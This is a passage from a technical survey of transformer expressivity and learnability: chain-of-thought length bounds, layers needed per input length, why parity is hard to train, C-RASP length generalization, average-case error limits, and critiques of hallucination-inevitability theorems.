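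Their proof shows that softmax transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that with enough written steps they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. But before the counter machine can start, the model must turn the order of the input symbols into a number. It does this by writing dummy symbols until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes the input. For an input of 100 symbols, this takes more than 10^30 tokens. The construction also needs relative positional encodings, which adjust attention scores according to the pair of positions involved. Without them, the transformers that Jiang and colleagues study cannot recognize palindromes, however many steps they write.

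In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) obtained short chains by letting the model size grow. Their softmax transformers simulate t steps of a Turing machine with a number of tokens proportional to t, but the number of layers and the width grow with log t. The vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1, with positions written in binary, so the right match is clearly separated from the wrong ones. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is harmless up to contexts of around 10^38 tokens.

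They also analysed models that periodically replace their working with a summary. Such a model may write for as long as before, but the text it must keep in its context grows only with the memory the Turing machine uses. The context window therefore limits such a model's memory more than it limits the total number of steps the model can take.

### How many steps a task needs

Counting Turing machine steps makes ordinary algorithms look slower than they are, because the head has to travel along the tape to reach each cell. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a random-access machine, which can fetch any memory cell in one step and is the model behind textbook running times. Each instruction takes at most about (log n)² tokens, or about log n if the program does no multiplication or division. Sorting 1,000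 items takes roughly 10,000 textbook steps, so it would take on the order of 100,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. Simulating a Turing machine could take on the order of 10 million. The construction for ordinary written tokens needs a transformer whose width grows with (log n)².

These are upper bounds on the length of a chain, so a model might be able to use a shorter one. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that for several tasks the chain cannot be much shorter if each attention head attends to a single position. The table leaves out constant factors.

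| Task | Steps needed | Steps that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n |
| Multiplying two n-digit binary numbers | n, for the middle digit alone | n log n, for the whole product |
| Finding the median of n numbers | n | n |
| Connectivity with E one-way links between V points | E log V | E log V |

The proof fixes a small share of the input bits in advance. For any such model with a fixed number of layers and heads, these bits can be chosen and set so that the heads keep attending to their positions, whatever the remaining bits are. Each vector computed from the input then depends on only a constant number of the free bits, and fixing a constant number of further bits for each written token determines that token. If the chain grows more slowly than n, this determines the entire chain and the answer while most of the input is still free. But the parity of a string cannot be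 determined while any bit is free, so the chain must grow in proportion to n.

By contrast, a single 0 is enough to show that n bits are not all ones, and one attention head can check for a 0 without any written steps. In this model, regular languages in AC0 need no written steps, and all other regular languages need a number proportional to n. Composing permutations of five objects is among those that need proportionally many steps, and this bound does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

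Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with chains that kept only every k-th running parity. On strings of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded as long as k was at most about three. This fits the theorem, which allows a chain to shrink by a constant factor.

The bounds are worst-case results and don't apply to every type of attention. Some softmax transformers with log precision can compute parity in a single pass, so they don't need n written steps. Amiri and colleagues point out that it is still unknown whether some other type of transformer can learn through training to solve these tasks with much shorter chains.

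### One long chain or many short ones

A system can also use its tokens for many short attempts and combine the answers. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved a theorem about majority votes on connectivity, but it applies only to chains of constant length. For longer chains, they used an abstract model and experiments.

Their test graph is a row of intersections. At each one, a short path and a long path both lead to the next intersection, and a third path is a dead end. The model receives the links of two separate copies of this graph, in random order and with random labels. It also receives a starting point and the far end of each copy, and must decide which far end is in the same copy as the starting point.

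Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on three kinds of chain: the shortest path, some path from start to end, and a record of a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and then tries another. All models for a given graph size trained on the same number of tokens. A chain counted as valid evidence if it began at the starting point, ended at one of the two far ends, and reached each new point by a link from an earlier one.

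| Training chains | Chains with valid evidence, five intersections |
|---|---|
| Shortest path | 0.0% |
| Some path | 11.16% |
| Depth-first search | 100% |

The shortest-path models could not look far enough ahead to tell which branch was right, so they guessed. There are three branches at the start and four unexplored ones at each of the four later intersections, so the chance of guessing the whole route is 1 in 3 × 4⁴, or 1 in 768. When the researchers sampled many short chains and kept any that reached a far end, accuracy rose as this formula predicts. Reaching 95 percent accuracy takes about 1,770 chains, if we count correct guesses made when every chain fails. With ten intersections instead of five, it would take about 1.8 million chains, while a single search would only have to be about twice as long.

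A model also developed longer chains without being given examples of search. After training on ordinary paths with three intersections, it produced valid evidence 21 percent of the time. After four more rounds of training on its own successful chains, some of which included backtracking, it did so 92 percent of the time, and its chains were longer.

Three open 32-billion-parameter models from the first half of 2025 followed a similar pattern on a graph with two intersections. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than chance, partly because they first described their approach. Majority voting over up to 64 chains helped only once the individual chains were long enough.

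The word "exponentially" in the paper's title depends on the abstract model, where a solver can look up only the neighbours of points it has already found. Mirtaheri and colleagues have not proved that transformers have this restriction. They also found that once chains are long enough, adding more votes can be a better use of computation than making the chains longer. Their result therefore applies to tasks where each step depends on the last, and does not give a general rule for dividing a token budget.

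### Does a claimed limit survive?

A limit proved for a single forward pass applies to a reasoning model only if it still holds after the model has written its steps. One can check this by finding an algorithm for the task, estimating how many tokens it needs at the relevant input size, and comparing that with the number the system may write. Tokens count only if they carry intermediate results forward, because a model with a polynomial number of filler tokens is still limited to TC0.

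A chatbot that must answer without writing intermediate steps cannot keep track of 10,000 swaps of five cups. This limit disappears if the chatbot may write 10,000 tokens, because one token per swap is enough. The limit applies again if the same model serves as a filter that has to reply "safe" or "unsafe" immediately.

For connectivity with 5,000 one-way links between 1,000 points, the formula E log V gives about 50,000 tokens, before constant factors. This search may well fit in a context window of 256,000 tokens, but it doesn't fit under a cap of 2,000 tokens per answer, and a vote over many capped answers is a poor substitute. Raising the cap would remove this limit without changing the model.

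Some limits remain however many steps a transformer can realistically write. Transformers that write polynomially many steps solve only problems in P. If P ≠ NP, they can't solve Sudoku puzzles of every size, because the generalized puzzle is NP-complete. They also can't play chess perfectly on n-by-n boards of every size. This second limit doesn't depend on a conjecture, because Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding which side can force a win takes exponential time. Every program that runs in polynomial time has the same limits, so they give no reason to trust a transformer less than other software.

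## Check size and training: from every input length to one trained model

A proof that no transformer of fixed depth can decide connectivity on graphs of every size does not establish what a 32-layer model does with a graph of 50 points. That requires a bound with explicit constants. Even when suitable weights are proven to exist, training may not find them, and determining whether it does requires either a theory of training or experiments.

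### How many layers a given length needs

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied log-depth transformers, whose number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. These can decide connectivity on graphs of every size and recognize every regular language. The same constructions also show how long an input a model with a given number of layers can handle.

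The method for connectivity is repeated doubling. The first layers mark every pair of points that has a direct link. The next round also marks every pair linked through a third point, which covers all points at most two links apart. Another round combines these pairs to cover paths of up to four links, the one after that covers up to eight, and so on. Each round takes two layers, and setting up the computation and reading off the answer take 18 more layers. The shortest path between two connected points in a graph of n points has at most n − 1 links, so log₂ n rounds are enough. Rounding cautiously, Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that d layers suffice for graphs of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points.

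For regular languages, including lists of permutations of five objects, the model merges neighbouring symbols in pairs. Each round of merging takes four layers, and the model needs five more at the end, so a model with d layers can handle inputs of length up to 2^((d−9)/4) + 1.

| Layers | Points in the graph | Symbols in the string |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 54 |
| 60 | about 1 million | about 6,900 |
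| 80 | about 1.1 billion | about 220,000 |

The paper's introduction has somewhat larger figures, such as 128 points and 107 symbols for 32 layers, because it rounds differently. A list of 1,024 permutations takes ten rounds and therefore 45 layers, which is within the range of existing models. The TC0 bound rules nothing out at lengths like these.

The formula behind the figures for graphs leaves out the number of tokens the construction needs. A graph with n points takes n² tokens for the graph itself and n³ filler tokens, one for every combination of a start, a midpoint and an end. A million points would take 10^18 filler tokens. A context window of 256,000 tokens has room for only 63 points, so beyond about 32 layers the window limits this method more than the depth does. The construction also needs some attention heads to attend to later positions, which a decoder cannot do.

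Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) had already shown in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that logarithmic depth is enough for connectivity when the graph is given as a plain list of links. Their model needs no filler tokens, but its width grows as a small power of the input length. They also proved that depth must grow logarithmically if a well-known conjecture holds. The conjecture is that a network of parallel machines, each with little memory, needs about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2.

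All these formulas give lengths that some setting of the weights can handle, but not the length at which a model starts to fail, because a better construction might handle longer inputs with the same layers.

### What depth and width bought in practice

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much depth and width trained models need to combine a list of permutations, giving the result so far after every entry. They used the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which are enough to make the problem NC1-complete. The models were trained on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations. A model's reach was the last position at which it was at least 95 percent accurate, and they kept the best of several training runs.

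One series of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The fitted line was d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the number of permutations, so doubling the number of permutations took about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. By this line, 6 layers reach about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. The other series had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. Its fit was n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, where w is the width, so doubling the width added only about seven permutations. If that line continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2^49 to match the 24-layer one.

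The imbalance agrees with the theory. A model with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0 even if its width grows polynomially, but this bound no longer applies if its depth grows logarithmically. A looped transformer can reach that depth by running the same layers several times before writing a token. Merrill and Sabharwal's version for regular languages repeats a block of eight layers and then runs nine more, so the same weights work at every length. Log-depth models still cannot solve systems of linear equations of every size unless circuits whose depth grows like a power of log n can solve everything in P.

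The experiment supports the formula for small models trained on a single task and tested at lengths that appeared in training. A language model has the same kind of layers, but it was trained on text and uses the same layers for every other task it performs.

### Why unlimited size proves so little

Every yes-or-no function on strings of a fixed length has a shallow circuit that is a lookup table, with one AND gate for each string whose answer is yes. For the parity of 100 bits, this circuit has 2^99 AND gates, or about 6 × 10^29.

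The transformer version needs only two steps. Sanford and colleagues note that if the vectors are at least as wide as the input is long, attention can gather the whole input at one position, and a feed-forward network of unlimited size can then compute any function of it. The claim that "some transformer gets this right on all inputs of up to 100 tokens" is therefore true of every task, so it is not evidence for any particular product.

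Real models are far too small to store such a table. A trillion weights of 16 bits each have 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings, while there are 2^(2^50), or about 2^(1.1 × 10^15), yes-or-no functions on 50 bits. Almost none of these functions can therefore be computed by any setting of the weights, whatever the architecture and whether or not TC0 equals NC1. But this counting argument doesn't identify which functions the model cannot compute, so it cannot show that they include a useful task.

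A lookup table is also useless for learning, because each gate stores the answer for one string and training on half of the strings would not determine the answers for the other half. Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds are more informative because the same few operations handle every string. Training could in principle find such operations from a modest number of examples, but does not always.

### A solution that training misses

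Parity is the standard example of a function that some transformers can compute but hardly any learn. Hahn and Rofin (2024) set out to explain this gap in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak had built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but training did not arrive at their solution. Older recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, learn parity easily.

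Hahn and Rofin's explanation starts from average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. Parity on 100 bits has an average sensitivity of 100. Majority on 100 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied. Majority's average sensitivity grows with the square root of the input length. The function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

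When attention averages over n tokens, flipping one bit moves the average by about 1/n. To compute parity, the model has to turn each of these tiny shifts into a different answer. It can do this with very large weights or with a normalization step that divides by a number close to zero. But magnifying small differences in the input also magnifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that for a highly sensitive function, even a tiny random change to the weights substantially changes the answers once the inputs are long enough. The weight settings that compute parity are isolated points, and gradient descent is unlikely to land on one because it changes the weights in small steps. In their experiments, the region around the solution for parity became steeper as the training strings got longer, while the region for majority did not change much.

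Experiments from October 2026 also suggest that training is the obstacle. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that small transformers fail on parity even on their own training data, a failure that a limit applying only to very long inputs could not cause.

Written steps remove the steepness, because each new entry in a running tally depends on just two bits. Amiri and colleagues point out that CoT helps in practice even with problems inside TC0, such as parity. Expressivity doesn't explain this, but the removal of the steepness does. Removing this obstacle doesn't prove that a transformer will learn the task. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) goes further by bounding the error of a transformer that learns the parity of all input bits through written steps.

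### C-RASP and longer inputs

Sensitivity explains one failure, but a user who trains a model on inputs of one length and applies it to longer ones needs a more general prediction. Length generalization means being right on inputs longer than any seen in training. More data or a bigger model does not always produce it. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) cite a 2021 study in which models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to add 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, could add 60-digit ones.

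The leading theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate directly into transformers. At each position, a C-RASP program can do three things:

- test which symbol stands there;
- count the positions so far at which some condition holds;
- compare counts, and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT.

"More a's than b's" is a program with one comparison. A program can also check whether brackets match when they nest at most four deep. If a is an opening bracket and b is a closing one, the number of a's minus the number of b's up to each position must be between 0 and 4, and it must be 0 at the end. The string aabb passes, with differences of 1, 2, 1 and 0. The string abba fails at its third symbol, where the difference is −1.

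A C-RASP program counts by attending equally to all earlier positions. It cannot look up the symbol at a given position or count modulo a number, so no C-RASP program can compute parity or compose permutations.

In 2025 Xinting Huang and others proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs if a C-RASP program for the task exists. For each training length, this learner picks the simplest transformer, from a restricted class, that makes no mistakes on inputs up to that length. From some training length on, the transformers it picks are also correct on longer inputs. The C-RASP hypothesis is that transformers trained in practice generalize to longer inputs exactly when the task has a C-RASP program.

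The hypothesis can make different predictions for tasks that look almost the same. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides, for any regular language, whether C-RASP can express it. One example compares strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers trained on lengths of up to 50 and tested on lengths of up to 150 generalized on the first language but not the second. In the first, the surplus of a's over b's is positive only inside ab and negative only inside bbaa, so counts can tell the blocks apart. In the second, the surplus is positive inside both blocks.

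Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories, including AC0 and TC0, and none of the seven explained all the results. C-RASP wrongly predicted that transformers would struggle with k-hop induction, a task that involves finding the previous occurrence of the current token, taking the token after it, and repeating this k times. Equal-weight counting is poorly suited to such lookups, but small transformers learned the task and generalized to longer inputs. Across all seven theories, predictions that a task is hard came true much more often than predictions that it is easy. Even a correct prediction of failure can rest on the wrong reason, as with parity. Large pretrained language models behaved differently from small transformers trained on one task, so neither kind of prediction necessarily applies to them.

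### How long is long enough?

The guarantee for the idealized learner holds from some training length on. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute that length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two levels of counting.

Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. A C-RASP program can check a proposed solution written as a string, where the number of x's is the value of x, the number of y's is the value of y, and so on. The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If a sufficient training length were computable, one could decide whether the equation has a solution by checking whether the program accepts any string up to that length. But Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no method can decide this for all equations.

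For transformers with fixed precision, there is a computable bound on how long the training strings need to be. This bound grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case training does require a string that long.

Even a guarantee with a computable bound can be worthless in practice. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a restricted version of parity. If a string may contain at most k ones, a C-RASP program can list the even counts up to k (zero, two, four and so on). The hypothesis then predicts length generalization for every k, but in experiments length generalization already fails at k = 50.

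Zetzsche and colleagues resolve the contradiction by counting training examples. A number exponential in the length of the program suffices, and the list of cases for restricted parity grows in proportion to k. A program that checks for more than k ones only has to store k, which takes about log k symbols, so a number of examples polynomial in k is enough. In their experiments, models trained on this second task generalized almost perfectly. The exponential figure is an upper bound, so it is consistent with the failure on restricted parity but doesn't prove that training needs that many examples.

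The learners in these theorems also fit their training data perfectly, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) extends such bounds to fixed-precision models with many layers and calls bounds for gradient-based training a major task for future work.

### Reasoning chains longer than those in training

A transformer can in principle solve every problem in P if it writes enough chain-of-thought (CoT) steps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this power remains if the model must also generalize to chains longer than those it learned from. They proved that with a finite alphabet and standard positional encodings, any problem whose CoT a C-RASP program can generate lies in TC0, however long the chain is. The idealized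 learner must therefore fail at some longer lengths on any problem outside TC0. Composing permutations of five objects is such a problem if TC0 ≠ NC1.

In the proof, Alice holds the input and Bob writes the chain. Bob can use only counts over the input and its last few symbols. Positions in a decoder never attend to later ones, so these counts stay the same however much Bob writes, and Alice can send them all at the start. Each count takes about log n bits and the program uses a fixed number of counts, so there are only polynomially many possible messages. Each message determines Bob's chain and final answer. A TC0 circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the answer in a table, without writing any chain.

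For parity, Kraus and colleagues give a chain that stays within these limits. The model writes "even", "odd", "even" and so on until it has written one more token than there are ones in the input, and the last token is the answer. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", so the answer is odd. This takes only a comparison of two counts, unlike the running tally from earlier, in which the model must find the next input bit at every step.

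Simulating a Turing machine requires operations that counts do not supply. The model has to go to a particular place in the text, and it has to find the most recent entry for a tape cell. Kraus and colleagues' remedy has two parts:

- **Signposts.** Every input symbol gets a unique marker, which the chain repeats whenever it refers to that place. The model can then look for a matching marker and does not have to work out a position.
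- **Value changes.** The chain records "0 to 1" or "1 to 0" and not just the new value. If a cell has changed to 1 twice and back to 0 once, it now contains 1. The order of the entries doesn't matter, so counts are enough.

With both parts and a supply of markers that grows with the input, the idealized learner can generalize on every computation a Turing machine can perform. The chain is only a constant factor longer than the input length plus the running time.

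The experiments used six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on lengths up to 30 and tested up to 60. On parity, an ordinary chain failed at longer lengths, while the value-change format worked up to twice the training length. On composing permutations of five objects, signposts extended the range to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes extended it further. These results come from the three best runs for each format. Kraus and colleagues also prompted each of three open models (7 to 70 billion parameters, from 2024 and early 2025) with five worked examples. Signposts generally raised accuracy, with larger gains on longer problems.

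The theorem limits the generalization that can be guaranteed for an idealized learner. It gives no length at which a real model breaks down, so a model trained on chains of 100,000 tokens could work well at 150,000 without contradicting it. The limit also depends on conditions on the alphabet and the positional encodings. A real model's vocabulary is finite, but so is its context window, and half as many markers as the window has tokens would be enough to get past the limit. Jiang and colleagues' counter-machine construction instead gets past it with relative positional encodings that no one has yet used to train a language model.

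*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) restates the result as a "CoT Learnability Ceiling". The text around the theorem mentions the finite alphabet and the positional encoding, but a reader who sees only the name could think the result limits everything that models with CoT can learn.

The one-layer transformer that Huang and colleagues analysed learns to track permutations of five objects in writing, and retraining it on its own solutions lets it solve longer problems. Every step in these problems has its own variable name, in clauses such as "c = −b". The names serve as signposts, and longer problems need more of them. Kraus and colleagues therefore see this earlier result as complementary to the barrier, though the two may seem to conflict.

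### When the training data teach a shortcut

Even at input sizes a model can handle, training may not teach it the algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, with an 8 percent chance of a link between each pair. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they got almost none entirely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten points each.

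The failure wasn't due to a lack of depth. For a simplified transformer with non-negative weights, Ye and colleagues proved that L layers can decide connectivity as long as no two connected points are more than 3^L links apart, and that no setting of the weights does better. Two layers are therefore enough for nine links, the length of a ten-point chain. Under Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 20 layers cover just one point. Ye and colleagues' transformer needs far fewer layers because each point's vector lists all its links from the start and each layer triples the distance covered. The number of layers a task needs thus depends on how the input presents it.

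The models went wrong because of their training data. Some of the random graphs contain connected points more than nine links apart, which two layers cannot trace. A model can reduce its error on those pairs only by guessing that two points are connected if both have many links. This shortcut is usually right on random graphs. Ye and colleagues proved for the simplified model that graphs beyond its capacity strengthen the shortcut during training, while graphs within its capacity suppress it. When they removed the graphs with longer distances, an ordinary two-layer transformer generalized to the two chains. Including a few graphs beyond the model's capacity did no harm, but leaving out the graphs at the limit of its capacity did. A one-layer model trained only on distances of up to two links failed at three.

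Models with the shortcut and models with the algorithm would score equally well on random graphs, so those scores can't be used to tell them apart. Training on harder examples made the outcome worse.

Looped transformers can run for more rounds on longer inputs, but trained ones can also fail on those inputs. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained these models to follow chains of relations, such as from a person to an employer to a city, on inputs of up to 12 tokens. The models kept working somewhat beyond that length. On much longer chains, their intermediate results degraded, and errors built up because the models rarely corrected them. On some tasks, they reached correct answers without representing every intermediate result.

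### Testing a claim at its actual size

Suppose a company has an 80-layer model read a log of 500 permission changes and answer immediately whether a certain user ends up with administrator rights. With a fixed set of users and roles, the logs that leave the user with those rights form a regular language. At ten tokens per change, the log has 5,000 tokens, which takes 13 rounds of merging and therefore 57 layers in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. The model has 80, so the theorem a critic might cite to argue that transformers cannot track state without writing intermediate steps does not rule out a correct answer at this length.

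The company cannot cite the construction as evidence that its model works, either. The construction shows that suitable weights exist for an 80-layer model, but training may not have found them. The model may instead have learned a shortcut, such as trusting the last line that mentions the user. Parity, another regular language, fits into the same 57 layers at 5,000 tokens, yet small transformers fail to learn it at all.

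A test on logs of about 500 changes would be better evidence than either theorem. It should include logs where the last mention of the user is misleading, for example because a later line changes the rights of the user's whole role. If the logs grow to 5,000 changes, the construction needs 69 layers and still fits. But the earlier test results would not cover these logs, because nothing guarantees that what the model learned extends to logs ten times as long.

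## Judge a claim about error rates

Testing a model on realistic inputs gives a failure rate for those inputs. Most impossibility theorems about transformers give no error rate. A few do, but only for random inputs and under further conditions. This weakens the argument, which some people make, that language models must often be wrong because of what transformers cannot compute. People often confuse these theorems with two proofs about hallucination and with the argument that small errors multiply over a long task, but those proofs and that argument don't use any property of transformers.

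### One wrong input is enough

The statement "TC0 circuits cannot compute f" means that every family of such circuits gives at least one wrong answer at infinitely many input lengths, though those mistakes can be extremely rare.

For example, let f be a function on strings of n bits. If the first half of the string contains a 1, f is 0. If the first half is all zeros, the second half encodes a list of permutations of five objects, and f is 1 if applying them in order returns the objects to their starting order and 0 otherwise. TC0 circuits for f would also solve the permutation problem, because putting zeros in front of any list turns it into an input for f. Unless TC0 = NC1, no TC0 circuits compute f.

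But a program that always answers 0 is almost never wrong about f. It can fail only when the first half of the string is all zeros, which is true of a fraction 2^(−n/2) of all strings. For 100-bit strings, that is less than one in 10^15. An impossibility theorem can therefore hold even when the error rate is too small to measure.

### How to disguise a hard list as a random one

The permutation problem itself does allow a conclusion about rates, because anyone can turn a hard list into a random one without losing the answer. Take three instructions for shuffling five cups, A, B and C. Draw three random shuffles R, S and Q. Insert "R, undo R" between A and B, insert "S, undo S" between B and C, and add Q at the end. Merging neighbours gives three new instructions:

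1. A, then R
2. undo R, then B, then S
3. undo S, then C, then Q

The inserted pairs cancel out, so the new list has the same effect as the old one followed by Q. Anyone who knows Q can undo it and recover the original answer. The new list is uniformly random, because R, S and Q each randomize one of its three instructions. Every original list, easy or hard, is equally likely to become any given new list.

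Suppose that a shallow circuit, meaning one of constant depth with majority gates, is right on 60 percent of random lists. Given a hard list, one can make many copies disguised by random shuffles, run the circuit on each, undo the last shuffle and take a majority vote. Each copy has a 60 percent chance of giving the right answer, whatever the original list was. There are 120^1,000 possible lists of 1,000 instructions, and with about 240,000 copies the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in that number. So some fixed choice of the shuffles must work for every list, and it can be built into the circuit. The new circuit runs the copies in parallel and counts the votes with majority gates, so it still has constant depth and polynomial size.

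A shallow circuit that is right on clearly more than half of all random lists would thus yield one that is right on all lists. So if no shallow circuit is right on all lists, none can be right on clearly more than half of them.

The majority vote stops working when the circuit is right less than half the time, because its wrong answers might agree with each other. *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2014) proved a much stronger limit. On random lists drawn from the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce, shallow circuits do hardly better than guessing, which succeeds one time in 60. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave another proof and applied the result to transformers. Its proof adds a random shuffle at the start of the list as well as at the end, so that the circuit's errors follow the same pattern for every original list. The circuit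 stores this pattern in a table and picks the answer that best fits the votes.

When the instructions can be any of the 120 permutations of five objects, a shallow circuit can guess the final arrangement correctly one time in 60, compared with one in 120 for blind guessing. It counts the odd instructions, which are those that amount to an odd number of swaps. Whether that count is odd or even determines whether the final arrangement is odd or even, which rules out half of the candidates.

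### When the limit on random lists applies

The limit applies to a log-precision transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps. It still holds if the model runs a constant number of forward passes, but not if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the list's length.

The proof also needs a slightly stronger conjecture than TC0 ≠ NC1, because the stored shuffles differ from one list length to the next and there may be no simple procedure for finding them. The conjecture is that NC1 is not contained even in non-uniform TC0, which allows an unrelated circuit for each length. Under this assumption, the limit holds at infinitely many lengths. He and colleagues assume that shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length, so their limit holds at all of those lengths.

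Models with constant precision stay inside AC0, and Miles and Viola's result holds for AC0 circuits without any conjecture. So does the corresponding result for parity, which He and colleagues take from earlier work by Johan Håstad. It shows that on long random strings, AC0 circuits compute parity correctly hardly more often than a coin toss would.

In the parity result, the advantage over a coin toss becomes small once the length of the list, n, exceeds (log s)^(d−1), where s is the number of gates in the circuit and d is its depth. For a trillion gates and a depth of only 10, this happens at trillions of bits, if the constant the theorem leaves open is around one. A real transformer's circuit would be far deeper.

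Finally, the lists must be random. He and colleagues show how much this matters using lists in which all but three instructions leave the objects alone. A shallow circuit can find the three by counting and then look up their combined effect. If nearly all the lists that occur in practice are of this kind, a model that writes no intermediate steps can be right nearly all the time, even though the worst-case theorem still applies to it. Peng and colleagues' bound on function composition, which also guarantees a share of wrong answers, assumes random lists too.

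Experiments by He and colleagues on small transformers show the expected decline. Without written steps, accuracy on random lists collapsed at 16 instructions for two-layer models and at 64 for four-layer models. Eight-layer models were still right 89 percent of the time at 64 instructions.

Their test of open Qwen3 models from 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, is weaker evidence. The researchers described the permutations as rotations of an object and asked for its final orientation. When the models had to answer without written reasoning, none was right more than 3 percent of the time, even on lists of four instructions. He and colleagues present this as the predicted fall to the guessing rate. But the models evidently failed for some other reason, because they did equally badly on two control problems that shallow circuits can solve at every length, and the theorem does not limit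 what a model can do with four instructions.

### Hallucination by construction

"Hallucination" usually means a plausible but false statement from a language model. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines the term more broadly. The paper assumes a "ground truth" function f that gives every input exactly one correct output, and counts every other output as a hallucination. It proves that for every computable model there is a computable f on which the model makes mistakes at every stage of its training.

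The proof uses Cantor's diagonalization technique. It lists all models in a table, with a row for each stage of training and a column for each possible question. It then defines the correct answers, in the last row, by adding one to each answer on the diagonal.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 4 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 7 | **5** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 5 | **3** |
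| "Truth" | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Model 1 is now wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. In a second version of the proof, the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 3, for example, is then wrong about question 3 and every later question, so each model fails on infinitely many inputs.

A model is wrong almost all the time when measured against this second f. But f's answers were chosen because the models do not give them, so this error rate does not show how often a model is wrong about geography or tax law. The proof also applies to any computer program that always produces an output, including the software in a pocket calculator.

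Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude, as a direct corollary, that language models without external aids, such as databases or human control, "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". By the same reasoning, no software could be used this way. The theorem does not establish how often a system's errors occur or on which inputs, the two things that determine whether people can tolerate them.

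*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the theorem about infinitely many inputs and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This does not follow, because an infinite set can be very sparse. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only ten of them are between 1 and 1 billion, inclusive.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes both claims in its title. They are compatible because users do not send all prompts equally often. For any probability distribution over prompts, some finite set of prompts carries all but a millionth of the probability. A table of correct answers for that set would fail on at most one prompt in a million, even though the diagonal argument applies to the table too. Nobody could write such a table for a general chatbot, but its existence in principle shows that the theorem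 sets no minimum error rate.

Xu and colleagues also consider models that may answer "I don't know". A model that never answers never hallucinates, but if it answers even one question outside its training data, someone can define an f that makes that answer wrong. The same is true of every prediction from examples, because the examples alone do not logically determine the next case.

### Hallucination by statistics

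In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive an error rate for base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Their theorem holds for any architecture, even if the training text contains no errors.

They compare writing with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half are random picks from a set E of plausible errors. A language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it would write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. The theorem is

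error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. To find δ, take all the statements that the model accepts. Then compare how often they occur in the model's own output with how often they occur in the training distribution.

The judge's two kinds of mistake explain the factor of two. If the judge accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model writes them too rarely. A calibrated model must then give the missing probability to other statements the judge rejects, and nearly all of it goes to errors when errors far outnumber valid statements.

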